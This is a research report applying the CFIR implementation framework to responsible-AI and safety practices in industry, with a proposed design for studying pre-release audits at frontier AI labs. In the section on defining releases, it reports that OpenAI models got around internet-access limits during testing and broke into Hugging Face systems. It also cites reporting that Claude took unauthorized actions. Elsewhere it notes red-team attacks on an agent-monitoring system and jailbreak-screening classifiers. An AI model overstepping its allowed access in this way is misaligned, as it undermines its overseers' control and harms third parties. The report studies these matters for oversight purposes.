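Some of the early findings are out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. In the earlier studies, many developers did not see fairness as relevant to their work, and those who tested for it mostly improvised. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialized jobs, routine tests and regular use of published toolkits. Most of this evidence compares different people at different times, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They too had noticed a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously.

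Although awareness has grown, more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies put responsible-AI work behind other AI development. Understaffing and short deadlines come up repeatedly, and startups have more trouble than large companies. As with cost in the reviews of diet policy, the frequency of these reports does not show that low priority separates companies that use a practice from companies that don't. The literature is poorly suited to testing this, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

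Deng and colleagues also report that practitioners see regulation as one of the main things that get a company's attention, even before it takes effect, because legal departments already have authority and budgets. Practitioners say it also helps when customers ask for explainable systems. Privacy consistently came first in the four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and the reviewers connect this to existing privacy laws.

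In Switzerland, however, the prospect of regulation had made some companies wait. Viganò, Hauser and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, interviewed 11 people between June and September 2024 and then held a workshop with 13 participants. They sorted the obstacles into five "pain points":

- **Economic:** companies had no dedicated budget or underestimated the time required. This was the most frequent complaint.
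- **Structural and procedural:** responsibility was spread across legal, IT and other teams, with little involvement from top management.
- **Conceptual and technical:** staff did not know what a principle such as transparency required in their daily work, or how to measure it.
- **Cultural and behavioral:** companies preferred to wait and see what others did.
- **Regulatory:** interviewees found the European Union's AI Act vague and did not know whether Switzerland would follow it.

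One interviewee admitted that a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead "might consider ways to circumvent such checks". The sample included ethics consultancies and a provider of AI compliance services, whose staff see many companies but are also paid to help with the problems they describe.

Viganò and colleagues then rated each pain point by how much a company can change it quickly without outside help, and by how easy it is to observe. CFIR ratings don't include either dimension. For example, a company could rate both its budget and the AI Act -2, even though it controls only the budget. Ease of observation matters because managers get credit for fixing problems that other people can see, so they may neglect equally serious problems that are harder to see.

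Skouloudis and Venkatraman (2025), in *Scratching the Surface of Responsible AI in Financial Services*, identified nine non-technical barriers from 15 interviews in European finance, including unclear roles, outdated processes and tight budgets. Finance had looked like a model sector in the 2023 interviews, but the unclear roles suggest that having a risk department doesn't settle who is responsible for what. The interviewees also considered the risks of generative AI, which produces text or images, more urgent than those of older systems.

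Ruster (2025), a literature review in *Responsible AI Practices*, identifies four common barriers: a belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, the division of AI work across separate modules and suppliers, and organizational culture. It concludes that technical approaches address only some of the levels at which these barriers operate. For example, a better fairness toolkit won't give an engineer the authority to delay a launch.

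### People who are not champions of the practice

Most of these interviewees were already committed to responsible AI. Hadley and colleagues chose people likely to take part in it, and Rakova and colleagues found many of theirs through referrals. Such advocates know the obstacles well, but they are more likely to blame budgets or managers than to suspect that a practice is a poor fit for a colleague's model.

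*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes research at one technology organization that wanted to introduce responsible-AI processes throughout. The researchers had planned to improve the organization's templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on meetings and talking to staff, they concluded that practitioners' resistance to using such tools at all was the more pressing problem. They conducted only five formal interviews, three of them with data scientists, and they warn against generalizing. But a study that interviewed only the governance team could easily have missed this resistance.

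Red teaming is closer to a safety method than most of the practices above. Red teamers try to provoke an AI system into harmful behavior so that its developers can fix the problem. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. Eleven said it took place only after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious problem required expensive changes.

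Some managers apparently preferred not to have such findings. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders (the "blue team") win. Another had worked on an AI system for weather prediction. When his team generated fake disaster reports, leaders found the results entertaining and thought they might be good for promotion on social media. When the team found that it could shut off the system's sensors and that the defenders had no way to fix this, the leaders ordered the team to stop.

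Some testing was narrow. In one government project, testers checked whether a chatbot would produce any of the four to five thousand sensitive terms on a list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer aimed to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety, because regulators were unlikely to single it out and more safety would make the product worse for customers.

### The findings in CFIR's terms

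The table below sorts the main findings into CFIR constructs. The classification is original to this report. It is based on published findings rather than transcripts, and no second coder has checked it, so another analyst would probably assign some findings to different constructs.

| Finding | Source | CFIR construct | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product development comes first | Deng and colleagues | Relative Priority | One construct |
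| Performance reviews give no credit for the work | Rakova and colleagues | Incentive Systems | One construct |
| Companies act after bad press | Rakova and colleagues | Societal Pressure | One construct |
| Boards work best alongside existing oversight | Hadley and colleagues | Compatibility | One construct |
| Governance loses money by slowing development | Hadley and colleagues | Innovation Cost, Relative Priority | Several |
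| Roles are unclear | Skouloudis and Venkatraman | Work Infrastructure, Planning | Several |
| Principles are too vague for daily work | Viganò and colleagues | Innovation Design, Access to Knowledge & Information | Several |
| Staff resist using the tools | *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* | Tension for Change, Motivation of deliverers, Compatibility | Several |
| Prevented harm is invisible | Hadley and colleagues | Innovation Relative Advantage, Reflecting & Evaluating | Several, none exact |
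| Companies wait for the law to become clear | Viganò and colleagues | Policies & Laws | Partial |
| A company aims for the least safety it can get away with | Ren and colleagues | | None |
| Managers want a test to find less | Ren and colleagues | | None |

CFIR covers the everyday obstacles well, and it would have helped some of these researchers separate problems they grouped together. For instance, the "economic" category in the Swiss study combines a missing budget (Funding) with the profits a company gives up when it restricts a project (Innovation Cost), and a larger budget would fix only the first problem.

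CFIR fits less well when the benefit is prevented harm. It counts observability, or whether people can see a practice's benefits, as part of relative advantage. This causes few problems in a hospital, where the barcode scanner logs each mismatch it catches. But an AI company whose review board has gone a year without a serious incident can't easily tell whether the board prevented a disaster or there was none to prevent. Staff may be convinced that the board is better than no board but unable to prove it to the person who sets their budget. A study of safety methods should probably rate observability separately.

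The last two rows are harder to classify. The leaders wanted a product that passed its test, and a more thorough test made that less likely. An analyst could file both rows under Motivation of High-level Leaders and rate them -2, but that would imply the leaders lacked motivation.

### Policies without practice, and practices without results

*Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025) reviews earlier research and offers an explanation for findings like these, based on neo-institutional theory. According to this theory, organizations adopt some practices because regulators, customers and peers expect them, whether or not the practices help with the work. This can create a gap, or "decoupling", in either of two places.

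**Policy-practice decoupling** occurs when an organization adopts a responsible-AI policy but does not carry it out. Deng and colleagues describe examples from finance, human resources and health care in which organizations formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. *Doing versus saying*, a study of large global firms, found that few of them had put responsible AI into practice extensively.

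In **means-end decoupling**, the organization carries out the policy, but the practice does not achieve its goal. For example, testers may conscientiously check all five thousand entries on the list of sensitive terms, and the chatbot may pass but still give a user dangerous advice in ordinary words.

Ren and colleagues, who use the same two concepts, suggest two reasons why the gaps last. Publishing red-team findings may damage a company's reputation, so the company has a reason to announce a safety policy but do little testing. When nobody can tell whether a practice works, organizations also tend to keep adding and reforming procedures, which uses up resources they could have spent on the original goal.

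Horneber also gives practitioners a key role, either as "institutional entrepreneurs" who try to change how things are done or as "custodians" who protect established practices. The volunteers of 2019 seem to be entrepreneurs. The resistant data scientists look more like custodians, although they may have resisted because they were right about their models.

#### The challenge to CFIR

CFIR's vocabulary assumes that the organization is trying. It makes sense to look for barriers only if somebody wants to implement the thing.

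Suppose a hospital buys barcode scanners because an accreditation body requires them, then leaves them in a cupboard. In interviews, the nurses correctly tell an evaluator that they had no training and no time. The evaluator reports low Access to Knowledge & Information and low Work Infrastructure, and recommends a workshop and more staff. But the director wanted the certificate and already has it, so the director sees no failure. The workshop will change very little unless the accreditation body starts counting scans.

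A CFIR user can reply that an evaluator can rate the director's intentions rather than take them for granted. Strong External Pressure with no Tension for Change, low Relative Priority and no Funding would be good reason to suspect that a policy is for show. The Outcomes Addendum also helps because it separates adoption from implementation, so scanners left in a cupboard count as adopted at most.

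This reply is good but incomplete, because a hospital that sincerely wanted to scan, and then lost its money and half its nurses to a new wing, could get the same ratings. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to find out what happens when an obstacle disappears. If the hospital hires more nurses and the scanners stay in the cupboard, the shortage was not the real reason. It also helps to see how leaders respond when a practice produces bad news. The weather project offers some evidence of this kind, since its leaders tolerated the red team until it found something serious. But this is one tester's account, and there can be good reasons to stop people from switching off weather sensors.

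Means-end decoupling is easier to record with CFIR, because the addendum already separates implementation outcomes from innovation outcomes. But the classification depends on how the evaluator defines the innovation. If it is "checking the chatbot against the official list", the testers implemented it perfectly and it failed to protect users, which is means-end decoupling. If it is "looking for ways the chatbot could harm people", they barely implemented it, and the same facts count as poor implementation. An evaluator should write down the core of the method before visiting the company, since afterwards it will be tempting to choose whichever definition suits the result. CFIR does not cover why a well-delivered method failed to protect anyone.

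Almost any failure can look like decoupling in hindsight, even when the gap between policy and practice is only a delay. Earlier studies found that practitioners rarely used fairness checklists in daily work, but by 2024 Deng and colleagues could cite teams that were adapting such checklists and building them into their routines. A researcher who saw only the early period might have concluded that the checklists were for show. It would be better to test for decoupling with a prediction made in advance, such as that a practice adopted for appearances will shrink once outsiders stop paying attention. Hadley and colleagues mention large technology companies that announced responsible-AI teams with fanfare and later dismantled them. This is consistent with the prediction, but ordinary cost-cutting could also explain it.

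### How far the findings carry to frontier labs

The studies keep their participants anonymous, so some may work at frontier labs, but probably not many do. The company red teamers in China, for example, worked on things like e-commerce, fashion, social media and an AI therapist. More than half of the red teamers had less than a year's experience, and five of the 17 interviewees were university researchers.

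Rakova and colleagues also excluded people whose jobs were purely research, which made sense for a study of commercial products. But at a frontier lab, researchers may be the people who would have to use a new training method, so the study left out the counterparts of the nurses in the scanning example.

The practices also differ. A separate team can review a finished model for fairness before launch, and if the model passes, the product doesn't change. A method that changes how a model is trained needs the cooperation of the people who run the training. It may use expensive computing time or make the model worse at other tasks, and undoing it may mean training the model again. Evidence about one practice is therefore a poor guide to the other on CFIR's constructs of Trialability, Complexity and Cost. Evidence about Compatibility may not transfer either, because an existing risk committee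 helps a review board but can't make a new method fit the code for a training run.

Relative Priority and Incentive Systems are better candidates, because they depend more on the company than on the practice. Low priority appears in studies from 2019 to 2025, in several industries and for practices as different as fairness testing and red teaming. It very likely affects frontier labs to some degree, though it could be milder in a lab with a large safety staff or worse in one racing a competitor. The lack of technical knowledge that Deng and colleagues report is a weaker candidate. Many practitioners did not understand the mathematics behind fairness metrics, but people who train frontier models are less likely to struggle with the mathematics of a training method.

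Surveys of expert opinion don't fill the gap. Ren and colleagues cite one in which 98% of leading experts agreed at least somewhat that labs developing artificial general intelligence should assess risks before deployment, commission outside audits and bring in external red teams. Agreement that labs should do these things doesn't show that they do them. Staff in many of the studies above would have said that their companies should run fairness tests, but the companies never ran them.

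## How to set up such a study inside a frontier AI lab

No published study appears to have used CFIR inside a frontier lab, so the design below is a proposal. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public institutions, cites the 2009 version of CFIR as a forerunner of its own measure of readiness. It treats CFIR as a test of an organization's general readiness, which is too narrow, since constructs such as Relative Priority concern a particular innovation.

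The nearest precedent is *Concrete actions to improve AI governance*, an Effective Altruism Forum post based on a July 2022 talk. It applies behavior science to **audit trails**, records of how a company developed a model that outside auditors can check. The author concludes that machine-learning teams in mid-size AI firms are the ones who would need to change, by documenting their work. The post groups the influences on those teams into awareness and ability, social and physical context, and motivation. These groups are close to Capability, Opportunity and Motivation, which CFIR took from COM-B.

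The post describes imagined findings and openly asks readers to pretend that someone had done the research. In it, teams release software so fast that they struggle to keep even internal documents up to date, and they worry that detailed records would expose customers' data. Some like audit trails because a reputation for responsibility helps with hiring, while others think small firms already face too much regulation. These findings are plausible and useful as a source of questions, but they provide no evidence about AI firms. There are also only a handful of frontier labs, and the post notes that behavior science works best with at least tens of firms and that other methods may suit a handful of organizations better.

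*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) has no real informants either. The researchers had language models play people in an organization that tries to use the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from a US standards agency. Testing interview questions on a simulated release manager is an easy way to find confusing ones, but the simulation can't show why a particular lab skipped an audit.

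### Defining the audit

The innovation in this design is an audit of each new model before release, by a team that did not train it. The audit, the lab and its staff are all invented. Damschroder and colleagues tell users to write down the innovation's core and adaptable parts before they start. The core could be:

- The auditors did not train the model and do not work for the manager who oversaw its training.
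- They test the version that the lab will release, with the same safeguards.
- They finish a written report before the release decision.
- Someone with the authority to delay the release answers the report in writing.

Without the second part, engineers could keep training the model after the audit. Further training can change how a model behaves, so a clean report on the earlier version would be weak evidence about the later one. The fourth part prevents leaders from filing the report without reading it.

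The length of the audit, the number of auditors and the choice of tests are adaptable. Damschroder and colleagues warned in 2009 that an innovation usually fits a new setting badly if nobody adapts it. Three weeks of tests, for example, would be excessive for a small model that sorts email. But a two-hour audit could have all four core parts and still find almost nothing. A lab could set a minimum by having the auditors state in each report whether they had enough time.

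A briefing for engineers, a practice audit of an old model, and a project manager to schedule the first few audits would help the lab get started. These are implementation strategies, and they stop once the audit is routine. The auditors' salaries, their access to the model and the days reserved in each release schedule are part of the innovation and have to continue. The project manager's scheduling is the most likely to be misclassified. If the audits stop when she moves to another project, scheduling was part of the innovation, and the lab needs to make it somebody's permanent job.

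### What counts as use

Adoption is easy to establish, because the lab's leaders have either decided to require the audit or not. For implementation, the evaluator could check the release records for each core part. In this invented year, each row counts only releases that also met the conditions above it:

| Condition | Releases |
|---|---|
| The lab released a new model | 12 |
| Auditors from outside the training team wrote a report | 10 |
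| They finished it before the release decision | 8 |
| They had tested the version that the lab released | 5 |
| A leader with authority to delay answered in writing | 4 |

The lab could truthfully announce that it had audited 83% of its models, even though it used the audit as designed on only 33%. The definition of use doesn't require a delay, so an audit still counts if the auditors find nothing serious and the launch goes ahead on time. Whether the audit protects anyone is an innovation outcome, which needs separate data.

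The words "new model" and "release" need definitions too. If small updates are exempt, managers have a reason to call a large update small. If "release" means public release, the audit comes too late for models that staff already use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how models at OpenAI got around limits on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The evaluator could therefore define release as the first use by anyone outside the groups that train and test the model.

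### Company, group or team

In *CFIR simplified*, Safaeinili, Brown‐Johnson and colleagues (2019) studied Primary Care 2.0, a redesign of care that Stanford piloted in one clinic. They asked people at three nested levels (the pilot clinic, its peer clinics and the health system) what the program meant to them. Medical assistants at the pilot clinic called it a better way of doing things. Leaders in the health system's administration described it as a version of the "advanced medical home", meant to meet four goals for health care. People at the peer clinics hardly knew what it was. A single rating for how well Stanford's staff understood the program would have hidden these differences, though only four of the 23 interviews were with leaders.

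A lab has similar layers. In the invented lab, the chief executive has approved the audit and hired five auditors. The post-training group takes a model that has learned from large amounts of text and trains it to follow instructions and behave well. The group keeps changing the model until two days before launch, so the auditors often test an older version. A product team that builds a coding assistant on the model sees the audit reports only after launch, if at all.

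| | Whole company | Post-training group | Product team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the audit requires | A rule for every release | An earlier handover of the final version | Time to act on the report |
| Is the audit in use? | In part | Seldom as designed | No |
| Main barrier | Relative Priority: launch dates leave no room for it | Compatibility: late changes are normal | Communications: reports don't reach the team |
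| Money for auditors | Funding | Financing | Financing |
| Chief executive | Leader inside the setting | Leader outside the setting | Leader outside the setting |

The remedies also differ. The chief executive could allow more time before launch, the post-training group could stop making changes a week earlier, or somebody could add the product team to a mailing list. A study that covered only the product team would probably recommend the mailing list, which would do nothing about the late handovers.

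An evaluator can reasonably treat the rest of the company as the Outer Setting. *A qualitative analysis on the implementation of a nudge intervention* studied three surgical departments at 19 hospitals and put the larger health system in the Outer Setting, along with California's regulations. But CFIR has no construct that exactly fits a launch date imposed by the company's own head office. External Pressure covers pressure to implement an innovation, whereas the launch date hinders implementation. The evaluator could give External Pressure a negative rating or add a new construct.

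Stanford's pilot and peer clinics did much the same work, but a post-training group and a product team do different jobs, so any difference in their ratings may come from the jobs themselves. Comparing several product teams would be a better way to learn why one team uses the audit and another doesn't.

### Who does what

| Person | Place in CFIR | In the invented lab |
|---|---|---|
| Invents the audit | Innovation Source | A university group or the lab's own safety researchers |
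| Must run it | Innovation Deliverers | The auditors, and the engineers who hand over the model |
| Can delay a release for it | High-level Leader | The chief executive |
| Manages both inventors and engineers | Mid-level or High-level Leader | The head of research, if the inventors work at the lab |
| Benefits | Innovation Recipients | Users and anyone else the model might harm |

CFIR counts people who deliver an innovation indirectly as deliverers. That includes the engineers, who have to finish early for every audit and may get only a list of faults in their work in return. An evaluator who interviewed only the auditors would miss much of the resistance.

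Recipients can also be deliverers. In their addendum on outcomes, Damschroder and colleagues give the example of a hospital that vaccinates its employees, including the nurses who give the injections. Lab staff who use the new model in their own work are in a similar position. The public has no say in the release, so an evaluator would ask the lab's leaders what they think the public needs.

An evaluator can easily misidentify who is able to delay a release. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) analyzes OpenAI's policy on severe risks and distinguishes what the policy requires of leaders, the board and an advisory group from what it only encourages or allows. A leader who is allowed to delay a release may never do so. The evaluator should ask when someone last did, and who made the decision.

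#### Inventors with no power over training

If the inventors work at a university, they can't try the audit on an unreleased model unless the lab gives them access. Their evidence comes from public models, and the lab's engineers can reasonably doubt that it applies to the lab's own models. The inventors and the engineers also have no shared manager to settle a disagreement about the handover date. Another paper on public models would probably not help much. The inventors need access (Partnerships & Connections) and an Implementation Lead inside the lab who is willing to argue for the audit.

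Inventors inside the lab can test the audit on the real model, and colleagues may already trust them. But the inventors can't make the post-training group hand the model over sooner. In CFIR, this lack of power counts as low Opportunity. More training wouldn't help, because the inventors already know how to do the audit. The head of research could settle when the handover happens. But if the chief executive is the only manager above both groups, the inventors will probably escalate only serious disputes, and routine late handovers will continue.

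The inventors may also be wrong about the reason. They may blame the engineers' priorities when the actual problem is that the audit software crashes, which the engineers are most likely to mention.

### Eight questions

Besides the open questions that every CFIR interview needs, an interviewer could ask:

| Question | Whom to ask | Construct |
|---|---|---|
| The last time an audit and a launch date conflicted, which one moved? | Leaders, auditors | Relative Priority |
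| What have auditors found that your own tests missed? | Engineers | Innovation Relative Advantage |
| What evidence would persuade you that the audit works, and have you seen any? | Leaders, engineers | Innovation Evidence Base |
| What would you have to change to hand over the final version a week earlier? | Engineers | Compatibility |
| If you thought a release should wait, whom would you tell, and what could that person do? | Auditors | Opportunity |
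| If an audit delayed your launch, how would that affect your performance review? | Engineers, product managers | Incentive Systems |
| Who designed the audit, and would you ask them for advice about your model? | Engineers | Innovation Source |
| Who discussed the last audit report, and what did they change? | All | Reflecting & Evaluating |

The first, second and last questions are about events, because people readily agree that safety matters. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a more hypothetical question, about whether an assessment framework would help organizations be quicker to shut down systems they should never have built. That is sensible before a launch, when people can only forecast, but once a lab has done a few audits, the interviewer can ask what happened.

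Some interviewees won't be free to answer certain questions. The interview guide in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) invites them to say so, and an evaluator should record these replies separately from ordinary missing data. If every engineer declines to discuss the last delayed release, the evaluator learns that the subject is sensitive, but not why.

### Did the lab fail to use the audit, or rightly refuse it?

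According to Reardon and colleagues, CFIR is most straightforward to use when an innovation is clearly defined and already has evidence behind it. Contingency management had evidence from trials with patients, but many safety methods have been tested only on small or older models, and better evidence can be very hard to get.

To see how hard, suppose that 5% of unaudited releases lead to a serious incident, and that the audit halves this to 2.5%. A standard formula gives the number of releases needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

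n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.025, n is about 900 releases per group. A lab that makes 12 releases a year and audits half of them would need 150 years to finish the study.

A quicker test would be to plant known flaws in test models and see whether auditors find any that the training team's checks miss. There is some evidence that outsiders notice things insiders don't. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that the frontier lab Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. But there was no comparison group, so Anthropic's own staff might have found them too if they had spent three weeks looking. And the target was a monitoring system, which is quite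 different from a new model.

If the lab drops the audit after two releases and the head of research explains that it "took nine days and found nothing we didn't know", an analyst would probably rate Relative Advantage -2 and report a barrier. But calling this a barrier implies that the lab should overcome it. The auditors may have found nothing because they were given the wrong version of the model, in which case the lab never gave the audit a fair chance. Or the training team's tests may be so thorough that the audit wasn't worth nine days.

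| Evidence | Failure of uptake | Sound refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The two audits | Lacked core parts | Had all four |
| Planted flaws | Auditors find some that the training team misses | Auditors add nothing |
| Records of the decision | The objection first appears when a launch is at risk | Someone weighed costs and results before setting the launch date |
| Other unproven methods | The lab uses those that cost no time | The lab holds them to the same standard |

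The planted flaws are the best evidence because they don't depend on anyone's account of their own motives. The records are weaker, since a lab that expects an evaluator can write a thoughtful memo. Removing the obstacle can help expose a policy that exists only for show, but it is less informative here. If the lab adopts the audit once it takes no time, the lab may have been right that the audit wasn't worth nine days.

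A refusal can also be in the lab's interest but harm other people. Suppose an audit causes a delay that costs the lab $20 million, and prevents an average of $5 million in losses to the lab and $40 million in harm to other people. The lab saves $15 million by refusing, but the world as a whole loses $25 million. Training or better scheduling wouldn't change the decision, but a law that made the lab pay for the harm might. Relative Advantage doesn't specify for whom the innovation is better, so an evaluator should rate it separately for the lab and for people outside it.

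Reardon and colleagues mention hybrid studies, which measure implementation and innovation outcomes together. A hybrid study seems the right choice for the audit. The evaluator would check the release records to see whether the audit was used, and would run the planted-flaw tests at the same time. If the audit missed too many of the planted flaws, the evaluator might recommend dropping it rather than promoting it.

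### Access and confidentiality

Blackwell (2025) writes in *Content Moderation Futures* that researchers rarely question technology workers directly, partly because of strict nondisclosure agreements and fear of layoffs. Blackwell's workshops still included 33 content moderation professionals from industry and civil society. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on 22 interviews, partly because interviews can reach workplaces that are hard to enter as an observer.

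*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is probably the best guide to what outsiders can expect at frontier labs. The team invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25, or 14%. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had left one. These 11 came from at least four companies, an average of fewer than three per company. That is enough for a study of opinions, but a CFIR rating needs several people in different roles at the same lab. The interviews were also mostly about the future of AI, which is safer for employees to discuss than why their employer skipped an audit.

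Embedded assessments may be a better way for researchers to get inside a lab. They give independent evaluators much the same access as an employee to the lab's systems, documents and staff, including interviews and internal meetings. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host them. The visits so far have been short. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident and could not query the model involved.

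An embedded evaluator could add the eight questions to an assessment with little extra work. But Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to escalate serious concerns to the board and, in some cases, to a government body, and an engineer who knows this may keep quiet about a skipped audit. Someone other than the evaluator could do the interviews, or the interviewer could explain beforehand exactly what they would have to report. The contract should also cover what happens if a court or regulator demands the interview notes.

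The lab will want to read the findings before publication. A good model is the data agreement in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), which gave the company that supplied the data 30 days to review the paper and ask for the removal of confidential information, with no other restriction on publication. Charnock and colleagues would also have evaluators indicate whether any redaction is material to their conclusions. Without that rule, a lab could remove a launch date that is essential to explaining the findings, and readers might not know that it mattered.

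Removing names would not protect everyone. Attributing a remark to "the head of post-training" at a known lab would identify the speaker to every colleague. Field and colleagues list all their frontier-lab participants as research scientists, with no employer, and let them review their quotes. A CFIR study can't describe roles that vaguely, because its ratings depend on who has authority over what. The evaluator could publish ratings for unnamed teams, merge senior roles and paraphrase sensitive remarks, but this would make the analysis harder for outsiders to check.

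### Few labs and fast change

Field and colleagues use "frontier lab" only for xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. As in the MOVE! study, some constructs would seem to make a difference by chance. If two of the five labs used the audit fully, this would happen with about three out of 30 constructs unrelated to its use.

Studying teams within one lab would give the evaluator more settings to compare. Reardon and colleagues find ratings especially useful with at least three inner settings, and a large lab may well have three product teams. But the teams share a chief executive and much of their culture, so comparing them would reveal little about how either affects adoption. The evaluator could also compare the audit with another safety method that the lab does use.

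A lab can also change during the study. Researchers visited the Stanford clinic five times over two years, and the health system's leadership changed partway through. In that time, a lab might release several models and reorganize its post-training group, so an interview in March may describe a process that no longer exists in May. Former employees may be able to speak more freely than current ones, but their knowledge goes out of date just as fast.

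One remedy is to tie the interviews to releases. The evaluator could talk to four or five people within a week of each launch, while they still remember it, and link each rating to a particular model and date. The core of the audit would stay the same so that releases can be compared, and the evaluator would log any changes to the tests or schedule. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with reports at least every quarter, partly because AI develops so quickly. Safaeinili and colleagues used "lightning reports", short summaries of findings in near real time, which also let clinic staff share their views with leaders confidentially.

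Reporting findings quickly can change what the study is measuring. If the evaluator tells the lab in April that engineers hand over models too late, and handovers improve in May, the report may be the reason. The evaluator should log each report, with its date, as an implementation strategy, so that nobody later credits the improvement to the audit's design.

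## What company documents show about incentives and product pressure

Until a frontier lab gives an evaluator inside access, outsiders must rely on what labs publish and what reporters find out. Labs publish policies on severe risks and, when they release a model, a **system card** that reports its abilities and test results. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published accounts of incidents, and Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a US company gives regulators before it first sells shares to the public.

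### What documents can and can't establish

Documents are most useful for dating what a lab did or promised. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR compared the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that, by December 2025, eight had set conditions for halting the development of a model. These companies might not have followed their policies in practice, since companies often adopt policies and don't carry them out.

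Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work in 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic dates the start of this work to early April, and Fortune (2026) also gives April. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) listed the move alongside the training pauses that followed incidents in July, so an analyst who relied on that article alone could wrongly conclude that the incidents prompted the move.

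Policies also change after they make the news. Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy in February 2026, and by August it had updated the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Researchers who study a lab through its policies should keep a copy of each version.

Documents record the reasons a company gave, which may not be its motives. In October 2026 a critic, Nathan Calvin, listed decisions that made him doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, recounts how the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with his own list, which included delaying a model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item. He is right, and more documents wouldn't help much, because a delay, for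 example, is consistent with caution but also with a product that wasn't ready.

The largest gap in company documents concerns safety methods that a lab neither uses nor mentions. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its monitoring had not covered all the runs in which models used tools and had concentrated on those the company considered riskiest. OpenAI had a working safety method but applied it only in part. It disclosed this after an incident in July, and without that incident outsiders might still not know. A lab that tries a method for a month and drops it has even less reason to say so.

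Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in an S-1. Anthropic's has 93 pages of risks, but Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). A risk's appearance in the filing is therefore weak evidence that managers worry about it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.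 Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, has no such requirement.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results.
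- **Politics.** Governments had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.
- **Feasibility.** One company may be unable to meet the highest levels alone. The research organization RAND calls its strictest standard for protecting a model from state hackers "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a public risk report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is a public list of nonbinding goals. One goal was to build an internal system that finds **jailbreaks** (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward program combined. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic marked the goal complete on October 6, 2026, in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Outsiders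 can check those dates, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

#### An insider's account

The employee who led the rewrite published his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and they reveal more about incentives than the announcement does. He had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to fix flaws in the policy's design. He denies that the company had only just realized that strong regulation was unlikely. The two accounts are compatible, since the company could have been responding to a problem it had known about for some time. But an analyst who read only the announcement would probably give politics more weight than he does.

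He credits the old policy with one clear success. Anthropic wanted its models to resist jailbreaks aimed at chemical and biological weapons, which required classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that partners who sell access to the models ran the same checks. These people had different managers and other priorities. Because the policy made the goal public and leaders supported it, anyone who obstructed the work could expect friction.

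The next level had no such effect. Its requirements seemed so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make small improvements and hope for more time. A finding that a model had crossed the threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop training. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

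A rule meant to make the lab careful therefore also gave it a reason to underrate its models' dangers. He was arguing for removing the rule, so he had a reason to stress its harms. But the remark is unflattering to his employer, which makes it more credible than most of what companies publish about themselves.

#### The critics

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi concluded that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments and would instead rely on arguments it found reasonable. He added that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company.

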